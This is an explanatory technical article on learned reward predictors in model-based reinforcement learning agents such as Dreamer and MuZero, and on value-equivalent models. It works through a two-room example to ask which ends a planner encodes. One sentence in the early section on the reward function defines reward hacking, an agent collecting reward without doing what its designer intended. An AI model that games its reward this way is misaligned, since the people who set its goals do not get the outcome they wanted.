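# Learned reward predictors in model-based agents, and which ends they encode

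## Reward, reward predictors and final ends

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from numerical scores rather than being shown the right move. It tries actions, receives a score after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total. Go-playing programs, robots and online advertising systems have all learned this way.

Some of these programs also learn a model of their environment and use it to simulate courses of action before they act. Dreamer and MuZero are the best-known examples. The environment gives no reward for simulated actions, so the program also has to learn to predict reward. It then acts on its own predictions, which makes it unclear what it is ultimately acting for.

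### The loop, and a building with two rooms

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state (such as a chess position or a robot's location) and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule or network that picks its actions. In the simplest setting the agent sees the whole state, but a robot in a maze sees only the stretch of corridor in front of it, so it has to keep an internal record of what it has seen.

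Suppose an agent starts in room A of a two-room building. It can "stay", which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, or "go" to room B, which gives a reward of 0. In B it can take a coin, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

The agent's task is to maximise the return: the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on, the return is

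G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no fixed end, and it favours the quicker of two routes to the same reward: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

With γ = 0.9, staying in A has a return of 0.5. Going to B and taking the coin has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the best policy is to go. With γ = 0.4, going would have a return of only 0.4, so the best policy would be to stay.

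A value function estimates the expected return from a state onward under a given policy. Under the best policy, room B has a value of 1 and room A a value of 0.9. The Bellman equation defines the value of a state under the best policy as the largest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and γ times the value of the next state. For room A, this is the larger of 0.5 and 0 + 0.9 × 1. An agent with a good estimate of the next state's value can therefore judge an action by looking one step ahead.

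### Learning with and without a model

An agent can arrive at those values in two broad ways. A model-free agent learns them, or learns a policy directly, from the rewards it receives, without modelling how the environment works. In Q-learning, a standard model-free method, the agent keeps a number Q for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the Q of the action it just took part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest Q in the new state.

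Suppose all the numbers start at zero and the agent moves each one halfway toward its target at every update. On the first trip to B, the number for taking the coin rises to 0.5, but the number for "go" does not change, because nothing in B has a value yet. "Go" rises to 0.225 on the second trip, 0.45 on the third and about 0.62 on the fourth, when it first exceeds the 0.5 that staying is worth. The coin's value thus reaches room A gradually, over repeated visits. The agent has to make the early trips as experiments, because "go" does not yet have the higher number.

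A model-based agent learns a world model that predicts which state follows from each action and what reward comes with it. Murphy describes two ways to use this model to choose actions. The agent can compute a policy from it, or search ahead through it each time it has to act. In practice, researchers alternate between learning the model and using it, so the partly learned model guides which experience the agent collects next.

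Suppose that the model is a simple table and that the agent has stayed once and fetched the coin once. The table is now a complete model of the building, so the agent can simulate two sequences, called imagined rollouts, without moving. In one it stays, for a predicted reward of 0.5. In the other it goes, for a predicted reward of 0, and then takes the coin, for a predicted reward of 1. The planner, the procedure that compares rollouts, discounts and adds the rewards, which gives 0.5 for staying and 0.9 for going. The agent needed only one trip to the coin, while the model-free agent needed four. A neural network would need many more examples than the table, but the saving in real experience is still the usual reason for building a model. It matters most where real experience is expensive to collect, as with a robot that can break.

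### Four things that people call "the reward"

Writers on reinforcement learning use the word "reward" loosely, which usually causes no problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the reward function the "immediate feedback signal" from the environment, which doesn't distinguish a rule from the numbers it produces. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent." Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls. But for an agent that plans inside a learned model, at least four things need separate names.

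| | Where it sits | What goes into it | When it comes into play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | In the environment, or in code that the designer wrote | The actual state and action | At every real step |
| Reward signal | On the channel from environment to agent | The reward function's verdict on the step just taken | At every real step, as data for learning |
| Reward predictor | In the agent, as part of its world model | The agent's internal code for a state, and a possible action | At every imagined step |
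| Value function | In the agent | The agent's internal code for a state | When the agent weighs up what lies beyond the next step |

The reward function is a rule that gives 1 for a coin, 0.5 for staying in A, and 0 for anything else. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas points out that machine learning researchers design the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve. If the rule expresses that goal badly, the agent may collect a lot of reward without doing what its designer intended. This failure is called reward hacking.

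Whether the rule that determines reward belongs to the agent or the environment is partly a matter of how one describes the system. One of Murphy's diagrams shows the agent computing its rewards by checking its state against a stored goal, but in the formal treatment a few pages later, the environment sends them. The second description is more natural for Dreamer and MuZero, since they usually learn from a score that a game or simulator produces.

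The reward signal is the number that arrives at a given step, such as 1 when the agent takes the coin. It exists only for steps that happen. After training, the signal can usually keep arriving without affecting what the agent does, because a typical policy takes states as input, not rewards.

The reward predictor is a function trained on past reward signals. It outputs an expected reward, which need not equal any reward the agent ever receives. If a caretaker puts the coin in room B only half the time, the signal for reaching for it is 1 on some days and 0 on others, but a well-trained predictor outputs 0.5 every time. Going to B is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the planner should choose to stay.

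Researchers often call a reward predictor a reward model, but the phrase can also mean a learned network that does the reward function's job. Murphy describes one such network, MineCLIP, which a team built to train agents on tasks in the video game Minecraft such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". They trained it beforehand on a large collection of videos with matching text, and it scores how well the last few frames of play fit the instruction. The agent learns from this score, which is the signal that a reward predictor would learn to anticipate. The "reward model" that language-model developers train on human ratings is also a stand-in for the reward function.

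The reward predictor estimates the reward for a single step, while the value function estimates the reward from a state onward. For the step from A to B, a perfect predictor outputs 0, but a perfect value function assigns B a value of 1. Planners commonly simulate a limited number of steps, add up the predicted rewards, and use the value function to estimate the reward after the last simulated step.

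### Final and instrumental ends

An agent pursues a final end for its own sake and an instrumental end because it leads to something else. The distinction between reward and value closely matches this old philosophical one. Haas calls reward the "intrinsic desirability" of a state or action and contrasts it with expected value, which a state can have solely because of what comes after it. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has high expected value because it is needed to make the coffee.

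In the two-room building, taking the coin corresponds to the coffee and going to B to the grinding. Going to B brings a reward of 0, and its value of 0.9 comes entirely from the coin. Two changes to the building show that the agent pursues the coin wherever it is and goes to B only to get it. If the coin is removed, going to B is worth 0, and an agent that has learned of the removal stays in A. If the coin is instead put in room A, taking it becomes a third option there, and the agent takes it for a return of 1 and has no reason to go to B.

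Staying in A also counts as a final end, though a weaker one, since its reward of 0.5 comes from the act itself rather than from anything it leads to. An agent can have several final ends and trade them off at a rate that depends partly on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the coin as long as the coin's reward exceeds 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

All of this takes the reward function as given and infers the agent's ends from it. This is the usual practice, and it is encouraged by the field's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals come down to maximising accumulated reward. But the reward function is a rule in the environment, and whether a particular agent's ends match it depends on what goes on inside that agent.

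### Two tests for where the ends lie

The comparison test identifies the standard an agent uses to compare possible futures. A chess program that searches ahead using the actual rules of chess scores each imagined game by the real criterion, checkmate, so its standard is the reward function itself. The Q-learning agent in the two rooms chooses by comparing two stored numbers, 0.5 and 0.9, and taking the larger, without consulting the reward function.

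The alteration test identifies which part of the whole arrangement would redirect the agent's behaviour if somebody altered that part alone. The result depends partly on whether the agent keeps learning. Once the Q-learning agent's numbers have settled, overwriting the number for "go" with 0 makes the agent stay in A at once. But if it keeps learning and occasionally tries the other door, one trip raises the number to 0.45 and a second to 0.675, and the agent goes back to fetching the coin. If we instead keep the original numbers and alter the reward function so that the coin brings nothing, the agent walks to B three more times before the number for "go" drops below 0.5, and then it stays in A for good. With learning switched off, the edit to the stored number is permanent and the edit to the reward function never affects the agent's behaviour.

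An alteration redirects an agent's ends only if it changes what the agent steers towards across many layouts of the building, not just the path it takes in one. If the agent's world model is altered so that every imagined attempt to go to room B ends at a wall, a model-based agent will stay in room A, but only because its model no longer contains a route to B. If the coin is put in room A, the agent will still take it.

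The two tests can also give different results. By the comparison test, the Q-learning agent's standard is its table of stored numbers. But it would be odd to locate the agent's final ends there while it is still learning, because the table is an estimate of the return, and further experience corrects its errors. Experience does not correct the reward function in this way, because the coin's reward is whatever the designer says it is.

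A reward predictor resembles both the table and the reward function. Like the table, it is an estimate that the agent learns from reward signals and keeps revising. Like the reward function, it assigns a number to each step when the planner compares futures, and nothing corrects that number during planning. As long as its outputs are right, as they were in the two rooms, the planner picks the coin whichever resemblance matters more. But the planner never receives the environment's reward for a future that it only simulates. Does it then pursue the ends that the designer wrote into the reward function, or those that the predictor happens to encode?

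## How Dreamer and MuZero learn and use predicted reward

The ends a planner pursues depend partly on what trains its reward predictor, and on whether the environment's reward can affect the agent's choices without going through the predictor. Dreamer and MuZero differ in both respects. They also use predicted rewards at different times. Dreamer uses them to train a policy in advance, while MuZero uses them to search for a move each time it acts.

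### Dreamer's world model

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the third generation of Dreamer. The agent consists of three neural networks: a world model, a critic (the value function) and an actor (the policy). All three train at the same time on stretches of past experience stored in a replay buffer, while the agent keeps acting and adding new experience to the buffer.

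Dreamer represents a situation as a latent state with two parts. One part, h, is a memory that a recurrent network updates from the previous latent state and action. The other part, z, is a code for the current observation that an encoder network computes from the frame and h. A dynamics predictor learns to predict z from h alone. Once its predictions are good, the model can use them in place of the encoder's code and simulate many actions ahead without another frame.

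Three more networks take the latent state as input. A decoder reconstructs the observation, a reward predictor outputs an expected reward, and a continuation predictor outputs the probability that the episode continues. The reward predictor does not receive the action directly, but the action has already changed h, so in effect the predictor scores the situation that the action led to.

The main part of the world model's training loss is

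L = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

where x is the observation that arrived, r is the reward signal, and c is a flag that is 1 if the episode continued and 0 if it ended. Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened. Two further terms pull the dynamics predictor's guess and the encoder's code towards each other, with ten times as much weight on improving the guess as on making the code easier to guess.

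Predicting reward can require memory as well as perception. The preprint of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), describes the reward function for its hardest task, finding a diamond in Minecraft. The environment gives a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from a log to a diamond, but only the first time the agent obtains the item in an episode. The predictor can be accurate only if the latent state records which milestones the agent has already passed. The agent's input includes the largest number of each item it has held so far. The first log is both a final and an instrumental end, because it brings a reward in itself and the agent needs it to make planks, which bring another.

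### What the reward predictor outputs

The reward predictor assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible rewards, called bins. The bins range from about −485 million to 485 million and are closer together near zero. The predicted reward is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. In training, the target for each reward is a pair of weights on the two nearest bins, an encoding called two-hot.

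If two neighbouring bins are at 0 and 1.72, a reward of 1 becomes a weight of 0.58 on the upper bin and 0.42 on the lower one, because 0.58 × 1.72 is about 1. With the caretaker who puts the coin in room B only half the time, the weight on the upper bin averages 0.29. The prediction is then 0.29 × 1.72, or about 0.5, which is the average reward from the coin.

Hafner and colleagues also describe a simpler loss that would not give this result. It is the squared error in predicting a compressed version of the reward, ln(|r| + 1) with the sign of r. On the same coin, the network would learn the average of ln 2 and 0, which is 0.35, and undoing the compression gives 0.41. An agent with this predictor would pass up the coin for a sure reward of 0.45. One passage of the paper names this compressed error as the reward predictor's loss, but Hafner and colleagues finally apply the two-hot loss to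 rewards. So the choice of loss, as well as the reward signals, affects what the predictor encodes.

Dreamer's reward predictor outputs zero for every input before training starts. Hafner and colleagues noticed that randomly initialised reward predictors and critics could output large rewards, which delayed the start of learning, so they set the output weights of both networks to zero. Every bin then has the same probability, and because the bins are symmetrical about zero, their average is zero. Bin values reach the hundreds of millions, so even a slight random imbalance in the probabilities could produce an enormous prediction. In the preprint, they describe their aim as an agent that "does not hallucinate rewards and values at initialization". A new Dreamer agent therefore has no preferences among imagined futures, and it acquires them from reward signals.

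### Scoring an imagined rollout

To train the actor and the critic, Dreamer takes a latent state from replayed experience and simulates about 15 steps forward from it. At each step the actor picks an action, the world model updates h and predicts z, and the model's reward and continuation predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode continues.

Fifteen steps are far too few to find a diamond, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes. The critic therefore estimates the reward that lies beyond the rollout, and a quantity called the λ-return (lambda-return) blends that estimate with the predicted rewards. For step t of the rollout it is

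Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁)

where rₜ is the predicted reward, cₜ is the continuation prediction, vₜ₊₁ is the critic's value for the next state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At the end of the rollout, the return is simply the critic's value. Hafner and colleagues write the critic's value with the index t. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the value of the next state, as here, which avoids counting a step's reward twice. At λ = 0, each return includes one predicted reward and leaves the rest to the critic. At λ = 1, it includes every predicted reward in the rollout, and the critic matters only at the end. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.997.

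Take the agent in room A again, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95. Suppose that its critic still values room B at 0.4, when the right value is 1. The agent imagines going to B and taking the coin, and the calculation runs backwards from the end. Taking the coin ends the episode, so c is 0 and the return from B is just the predicted reward, 1. The step from A to B has a predicted reward of 0 and the episode continues, so its return is

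0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.873.

This return is well above the 0.5 for staying and close to the correct 0.9, even though the critic's estimate for B is far too low. At λ = 0 the return would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so staying would look better.

An error in the reward predictor does more damage. If the predictor outputs 0.5 for the coin instead of 1, the return for going falls to 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.446, and the actor learns to stay in A.

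The actor learns by making imagined actions more likely when their return exceeded the critic's estimate for the state, and less likely when it fell short. When returns vary widely, the loss divides them by their typical range, so multiplying every reward by 100 would hardly change what the actor learns. The actor also receives a small bonus for varying its choices, which makes it explore. In the two rooms, this bonus is at most 0.0002 per step, compared with a difference of 0.4 between going and staying, so it matters only when two options are nearly equal.

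### Real rewards and the critic

The critic learns to predict the λ-returns of imagined rollouts, but it also trains on real rewards. Hafner and colleagues compute a second set of λ-returns along replayed experience, using the rewards the environment gave and the value estimates from imagined rollouts that start at the same states. The loss on these returns has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the loss on imagined returns. They added it to improve the critic in environments where reward is hard to predict.

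This lets the environment's reward reach the actor without passing through the reward predictor. Suppose again that the predictor keeps outputting 0.5 for a coin that pays 1. If the critic trains on equal numbers of imagined and replayed visits to room B, it settles at a value of (0.5 + 0.3 × 1) / 1.3, or about 0.62. In the rollout that includes the coin, the better critic raises the return for going only from 0.446 to 0.455, still less than the return for staying. But if the rollout had ended on arrival in B, the return for going would be 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.55, and the actor would learn to go. Real reward can therefore make up for a faulty predictor mainly when the reward lies beyond the end of the rollout.

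When Dreamer acts in the environment, it updates its latent state from the new frame and samples an action from the actor. It does not look ahead, so it does not use the reward predictor at that point.

### MuZero's model and its training

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero had learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, using the real rules of each game to search ahead. MuZero searches with a learned model instead, which has three functions:

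s⁰ = representation(past observations)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = dynamics(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = prediction(sᵏ)

MuZero's representation function turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state, so it includes the reward predictor. The prediction function outputs a value and the policy prior, which is a probability for each action. The index k counts imagined steps.

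MuZero's latent states have to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, but they don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. For this reason, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) classifies MuZero's model as value-equivalent.

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, encodes the starting position, and runs the model forward through the five actions that the agent actually took. It does not feed in the later observations. The loss adds up the errors over these steps:

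loss = Σₖ [reward error(uₖ, rᵏ) + value error(zₖ, vᵏ) + policy error(πₖ, pᵏ)] + weight penalty

The reward target uₖ is the reward received at that step. The policy target πₖ is the distribution over actions that MuZero's search produced there, so the policy prior learns to predict the search's output. In Atari games, the value target zₖ is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards plus the search's value estimate ten steps later. The environment's reward therefore directly trains both the value function and the reward predictor, and in Atari the search uses both.

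MuZero trains its reward predictor on latent states that the model has imagined without seeing the observations, the same kind of state the predictor later scores. DreamerV3 trains its reward predictor on latent states that the encoder computes from real frames and then applies it to imagined ones. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) addresses this mismatch in a navigation agent built on Dreamer by adding a second reward loss on multi-step rollouts without observations.

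### MuZero's search

MuZero chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures one branch at a time from the current latent state. Each simulation starts at this root and moves down the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest sum of its average score so far and a bonus. The bonus grows with the policy prior and shrinks as the action accumulates visits, so the search starts with the actions to which the policy network gives the highest probability.

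When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not yet tried, the dynamics function computes the predicted reward and the new latent state, which becomes a leaf of the tree. The prediction function supplies the leaf's value. The search then adds up the whole branch. For a leaf at depth d, the total from the root is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γᵈ⁻¹rᵈ + γᵈvᵈ

An action's score at the root is the average of G over all the simulations that began with it.

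In the two-room building, suppose that MuZero's value function also puts room B at 0.4. The first simulation through "go" stops on arrival in B, which gives G = 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The second continues to the coin, after which there is no further reward, and gives G = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The average is now 0.63, which is above the 0.5 for staying. A third simulation along the same branch raises it to 0.72. As the search goes deeper, the average depends more on predicted rewards and less on the value function's first estimate.

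After a fixed number of simulations, MuZero picks an action according to how often the search visited each one. The policy prior and the scores both influence this choice, because both affect which actions the search visits. Before comparing scores, the search rescales them so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which lets it handle games with very different points systems.

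### Go and chess without a reward predictor

In Go, chess and shogi, the only reward comes at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward loss out of training for these games and set it to zero in their summary of the equations. This is inconsistent with a footnote in their main text, which mentions a squared-error loss for rewards in the three games.

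The value function instead learns to predict the outcome, with the game's final result as the training target for every position. The dynamics function still outputs a reward, but no loss trains that output on these games. With no rewards along the way and a discount factor of 1, the total for a branch equals the value at its leaf.

AlphaZero's search stops at checkmate and uses the actual result, which the rules supply. MuZero's search can continue past checkmate, and it always uses the value function's output, even for positions where the game is over. By the comparison test, AlphaZero's standard is the real criterion in any line it searches to the end, and its value function elsewhere. MuZero's standard in chess is its value function everywhere, and it uses the actual results of games only as training data.

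MuZero has no working reward predictor when it plays chess, so if it has final ends, they cannot be encoded in one. When the same algorithm plays Atari games, it has a working reward predictor and uses it in every search.

### When the predictor affects behaviour

In Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision, and each calls the dynamics function at most once. Each decision therefore uses up to 50 newly predicted rewards, although the policy network alone plays well by the end of training.

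A trained Dreamer agent uses no predicted rewards when it acts, but it uses many during training. On Atari and Minecraft, DreamerV3 replays each real step about 32 times and runs a 15-step rollout from every replayed state, which gives about 480 predicted rewards for each real one.

The alteration test therefore gives different results for the two agents. If somebody stopped all learning and rewrote the reward predictor, an Atari-playing MuZero would use the new predictions in its next search, although its value function and policy prior, which the old rewards shaped, would still favour the old behaviour. Dreamer would behave exactly as before, because its actor was trained on the old predictions. If Dreamer's training resumed with the rewritten predictor held fixed, the actor would gradually learn to follow it.

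### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

DreamerV3 learns while it acts, so its own experience can correct its predictions. If the reward predictor overrates some step, the actor tends to take that step, and the predictor adjusts to the real reward. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which lacks this correction during training. It learns Minecraft from 2,541 hours of human contractors' recorded play, collected by OpenAI, and does not act in the game until it is tested.

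Training has three phases. The model first learns to predict video from mouse and keyboard actions, without any rewards. The researchers then add a reward predictor and a policy, both of which take the current task as an input. Finally, the policy improves on imagined rollouts while the world model and the reward predictor stay fixed. Murphy compares this to how large language models are trained, first on a large body of data and then with reinforcement learning.

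Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, and used the game events logged with the recordings to assign rewards of 0 or 1 for each task. The reward function is thus a rule that the researchers applied afterward to other people's play.

The reward predictor receives the task as an input, so it can score the same scene differently under different tasks. In tests, the researchers give the agent a fixed list of tasks: mine ten logs, craft twenty planks, and so on up to mining diamonds without limit. Under the first task, the log itself brings the reward. The agent does not need to represent logs as a means to diamonds, because the researchers' list already puts the steps in order.

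Numerical rewards reach the policy only through the predictor. The value function learns from predicted rewards alone, without DreamerV3's additional loss on real ones. The policy update is coarser than DreamerV3's because it uses only whether an imagined return was above or below the value function's estimate, not by how much.

The event labels influence the policy in one other way, by determining which human behaviour it copies. In the second phase, the policy learns to imitate the contractors only on clips in which the player accomplishes one of the tasks. In the last phase, a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of this imitator, so Dreamer 4's behaviour reflects what the contractors were doing as well as what the reward predictor scores highly.

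The imitator alone collected logs, an early step, in more than 99% of test episodes, and training in imagination did not improve on that. But it made an iron pickaxe in only 17% of episodes, against 29% after training in imagination. The imitator never found a diamond, while the full agent found one in 0.7% of episodes. In this experiment, predicted reward made the most difference on the longer tasks, where imitation often failed.

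Two design choices keep the tasks from distorting the imagined world. Hafner and colleagues do not train the video predictions on the half of the training data that shows a player succeeding at a task, because the model would then imagine success too often. They also give the reward predictor and policy access to everything in the world model but let no information flow back, so a task can affect the imagined future only through the agent's actions. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a reproduction of Dreamer 4 that uses the same one-way arrangement.

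### Dreamer-CDP and the latent state without a decoder

A reward predictor can use only the information in the latent state. In DreamerV3, the decoder, which reconstructs the observation, has the most influence on that information. Hafner and colleagues compared two versions of the agent on 14 tasks. In one, errors in predicting reward and value no longer shaped the latent state, and in the other, reconstruction errors no longer did. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3's latent state is therefore largely a general description of the scene, from which the reward predictor extracts the information relevant to reward.

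Reconstruction also pushes the model to encode details that may not matter for acting. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaces the decoder with a loss that trains the model to predict its own encoding of the next observation, and leaves the reward and continuation losses unchanged. The agent was tested on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, with a score that gives extra weight to rarely achieved goals. Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% and DreamerV3 scored 14.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dreamer-CDP also collected somewhat less total reward, 9.8 against 11.7, so the two agents are best seen as roughly equal. With neither the decoder nor the replacement loss, the score fell to 3.2%.

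Other recent agents, including R2-Dreamer, have also dropped the decoder. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tests a method for detecting unreliable imagination on R2-Dreamer and three other designs. The return calculation has changed much less than the latent state. *Perception into Imagination* (November 2026) still combines predicted rewards, continuation predictions and values into what it calls "the usual Dreamer returns".

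Hauri and Zenke also measured how much the reward predictor helps shape the latent state without a decoder. They retrained Dreamer-CDP so that errors in predicting reward could adjust the predictor but nothing upstream of it. The predictor still predicted reward in every imagined rollout, but the agent's Crafter score fell from 16.2% to 12.7%.

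## What a value-equivalent model must get right about reward

MuZero's model has to support correct values, but a value is a sum of rewards, and many different reward sequences have the same sum. A model could therefore give every plan the right total while assigning rewards to the wrong steps. If an agent's ends lie in its predicted rewards, the placement of those rewards separates what it pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. How far the model can misplace rewards depends on which values have to be correct, and for which policies.

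### The same updates

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the idea through a single step of lookahead. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator T turns v into a new function:

Tv(s) = the expected value of r(s, a) + γv(s′)

where π picks the action a and the environment supplies the next state s′. A model has its own rewards and transitions, and so its own operator, T̃. The model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if T̃v = Tv for every policy and every function in the two sets. The functions need not be the value functions of any policy. They serve as test inputs.

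Suppose a model of the two-room building gives "go" a reward of r and a probability x of arriving in room B, and otherwise ends the episode. For a function that assigns 1 to room B and 0 to the end of the episode, the real update for "go" is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the model's is r + 0.9x. These match when r = 0 and x = 1, but also when r = 0.45 and x = 0.5, or when r = 0.9 and x = 0. For a second function that assigns 0 to both room B and the end of the episode, the real update is 0 and the model's is r. A model that matches on both functions must therefore have r = 0 and x = 1, which is the true description of "go".

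Adding a policy or function to the sets can only remove models from the value-equivalent class. Grimm and colleagues proved that with all policies and all functions, the class contains only the perfect model or is empty. They also showed that when the rewards are already known, the transition models left in the class span at most S(SA − mk) dimensions, for S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions. For a maze with 104 cells and four moves, the bound is 43,264 before any policies or functions are added. Each pairing of a policy with a function lowers it by 104, so it reaches zero with four policies and 104 functions. Four policies are enough because "always go north" and its three counterparts cover every action in every cell.

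Requiring a model to match the true environment exactly would defeat the purpose of value equivalence, which is to spend a small network's capacity only on what planning needs. In experiments on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task, models trained on a limited set of functions led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small. The rewards were fitted separately, by ordinary regression on the rewards received, and value equivalence was used only for the transitions. The results therefore support leaving out details of the transitions, but they are not evidence that a model can learn where the reward is from values alone.

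### The same values

In their next paper, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, looked for a condition that does not collapse onto the true environment. They apply the operator k times in a row, which amounts to adding up k steps of reward and then k-times-discounted v. As k grows, the starting function matters less and less. At γ = 0.9 its weight after 50 steps is about 0.005. In the limit it drops out, and what remains is the value function of the policy. A model is properly value-equivalent for a set of policies if

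ṽ(s) = v(s) for every state s and every policy in the set,

where ṽ is the policy's value function computed in the model and v is its value function in the environment.

A model meets this condition exactly when one step of lookahead is correct for each policy on that policy's own value function, which is why the condition is looser. In the building, the only thing to do in room B is take the coin, so every policy gives room B a value of 1. The function that assigned 0 to room B, which ruled out the wrong models, is therefore not the value function of any policy. Without it, every pair with r + 0.9x = 0.9 stays in the class, even when the set includes all policies.

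The one-step and proper conditions also treat irrelevant detail differently. Suppose the walls of the building change colour, but the colour never affects any policy's value. The one-step condition with all functions requires the model to get the colours right, because some function assigns different numbers to red and blue walls. Under the proper condition, the colours in the model can change in any way.

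Grimm and colleagues used a maze of four rooms and 104 cells to show how much value-equivalent models can differ. In the maze, a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and entering one corner gives a reward of 1. They trained 120 randomly initialised models on each version of the condition. Models trained with a larger k differed more from one another but still planned well. In one properly value-equivalent model, many steps on the best policy's paths ran diagonally, which the real maze does not allow. Training adjusted the model's rewards and transitions together and compared only values with the environment, so neither had to be right on its own.

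Planning with such a model still finds an optimal policy for the environment, provided that the set contains every policy. Let π̃ be the best policy according to the model, and suppose that some other policy π has a higher value than π̃ in some state of the environment. Both policies are in the set, so the model assigns them their true values. Then π also has a higher value than π̃ in the model, which contradicts the assumption that π̃ was the best there.

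The proof requires all the deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state, but no others. If the set contains only "stay", a model that values "go" at 0.3 instead of its true 0.9 still meets the condition. The model's best policy is then to stay, which brings only 0.5.

### The twin building

The guarantee covers what the agent does. It doesn't cover which steps carry the reward, and this is easiest to see with a single policy. Write the policy's values as a list v, its expected reward in each state as a list r, and its transition probabilities as a table P. The Bellman equation then reads

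v = r + γPv.

If we replace P with any other transition table P̃ and set the rewards to r̃ = v − γP̃v, the Bellman equation still holds, so the new model has exactly the same values v as the old one. However wrong the transitions are, some choice of rewards therefore keeps the values correct.

In the building, under the policy of going to B and taking the coin, room A has a value of 0.9 and room B a value of 1. The reward for "go" then depends on where the model says that "go" leads:

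| Where "go" leads in the model | Reward for "go" that keeps room A at 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Room B, as in the real building | 0 |
| Room B half the time, otherwise the end of the episode | 0.45 |
| Back to room A, where the agent goes again, and so on forever | 0.09 |
| The end of the episode | 0.9 |

Grimm and colleagues use the third row in their own proofs. They compare a ring of states, which the agent moves around collecting different rewards, with a "false ring" in which every state leads only to itself and gives a reward of (1 − γ) times its true value at every step. Each state's value is the same in both rings, although the agent never moves in the false one. They also connect the idea to work by Richard Sutton, who in 1995 called a pair of rewards and transitions a valid model of a policy if it satisfies this equation, even when the transitions are not proper probabilities.

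The last row of the table describes a twin of the building, where "go" gives a reward of 0.9, "stay" gives 0.5, and either action ends the episode. An agent that starts in room B can still take the coin for a reward of 1. Every policy gets the same average reward in the twin as in the real building. An agent that chooses "go" with probability p gets an average of 0.5(1 − p) + 0.9p in both. By the proof above, the twin's best policy is also the building's best policy.

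However, the agent's ends differ. In the real building, the agent leaves room A to get the coin. In the twin, an agent in room A that scores its rollouts by predicted reward leaves for the sake of leaving, because no rollout from room A contains the coin. Someone who only watched the agent leave room A could not tell which of the two models it had, but the difference would show if the coin lost its value.

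If the agent can also leave room B, ending the episode with a reward of 0, then room A has a value of 0 under the policy of going to B and leaving. In the twin, room A still has a value of 0.9 under that policy, because the agent gets 0.9 for going to B whatever it does afterwards. The twin no longer has the right value for every policy, so it is no longer in the class.

The model cannot assign any other wrong reward to "go" either. If "go" has a reward of r, the policy of going and leaving requires r = 0, and the policy of going and taking the coin then requires that "go" always lead to room B. The model must now put the reward on the coin because the agent chooses whether to take it after moving. Where a step is always followed by the same thing, its reward can be moved earlier or later without changing any value.

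A milder distortion of the coin's reward is still possible. Suppose the model predicts that taking the coin pays 0.1 and leaves the agent in room B, where it takes the coin again, forever. The total is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, and leaving still pays 0, so the model is right about every deterministic policy. By the proof, an agent can plan perfectly with a predictor that gives the coin a tenth of its real reward. The error appears only under a stochastic policy. If the agent takes the coin or leaves with equal probability at each step, room B is really worth 0.5, but the model values it at 0.09. Grimm and colleagues use a similar three-state example to prove that the class for deterministic policies can be larger than the class for all policies.

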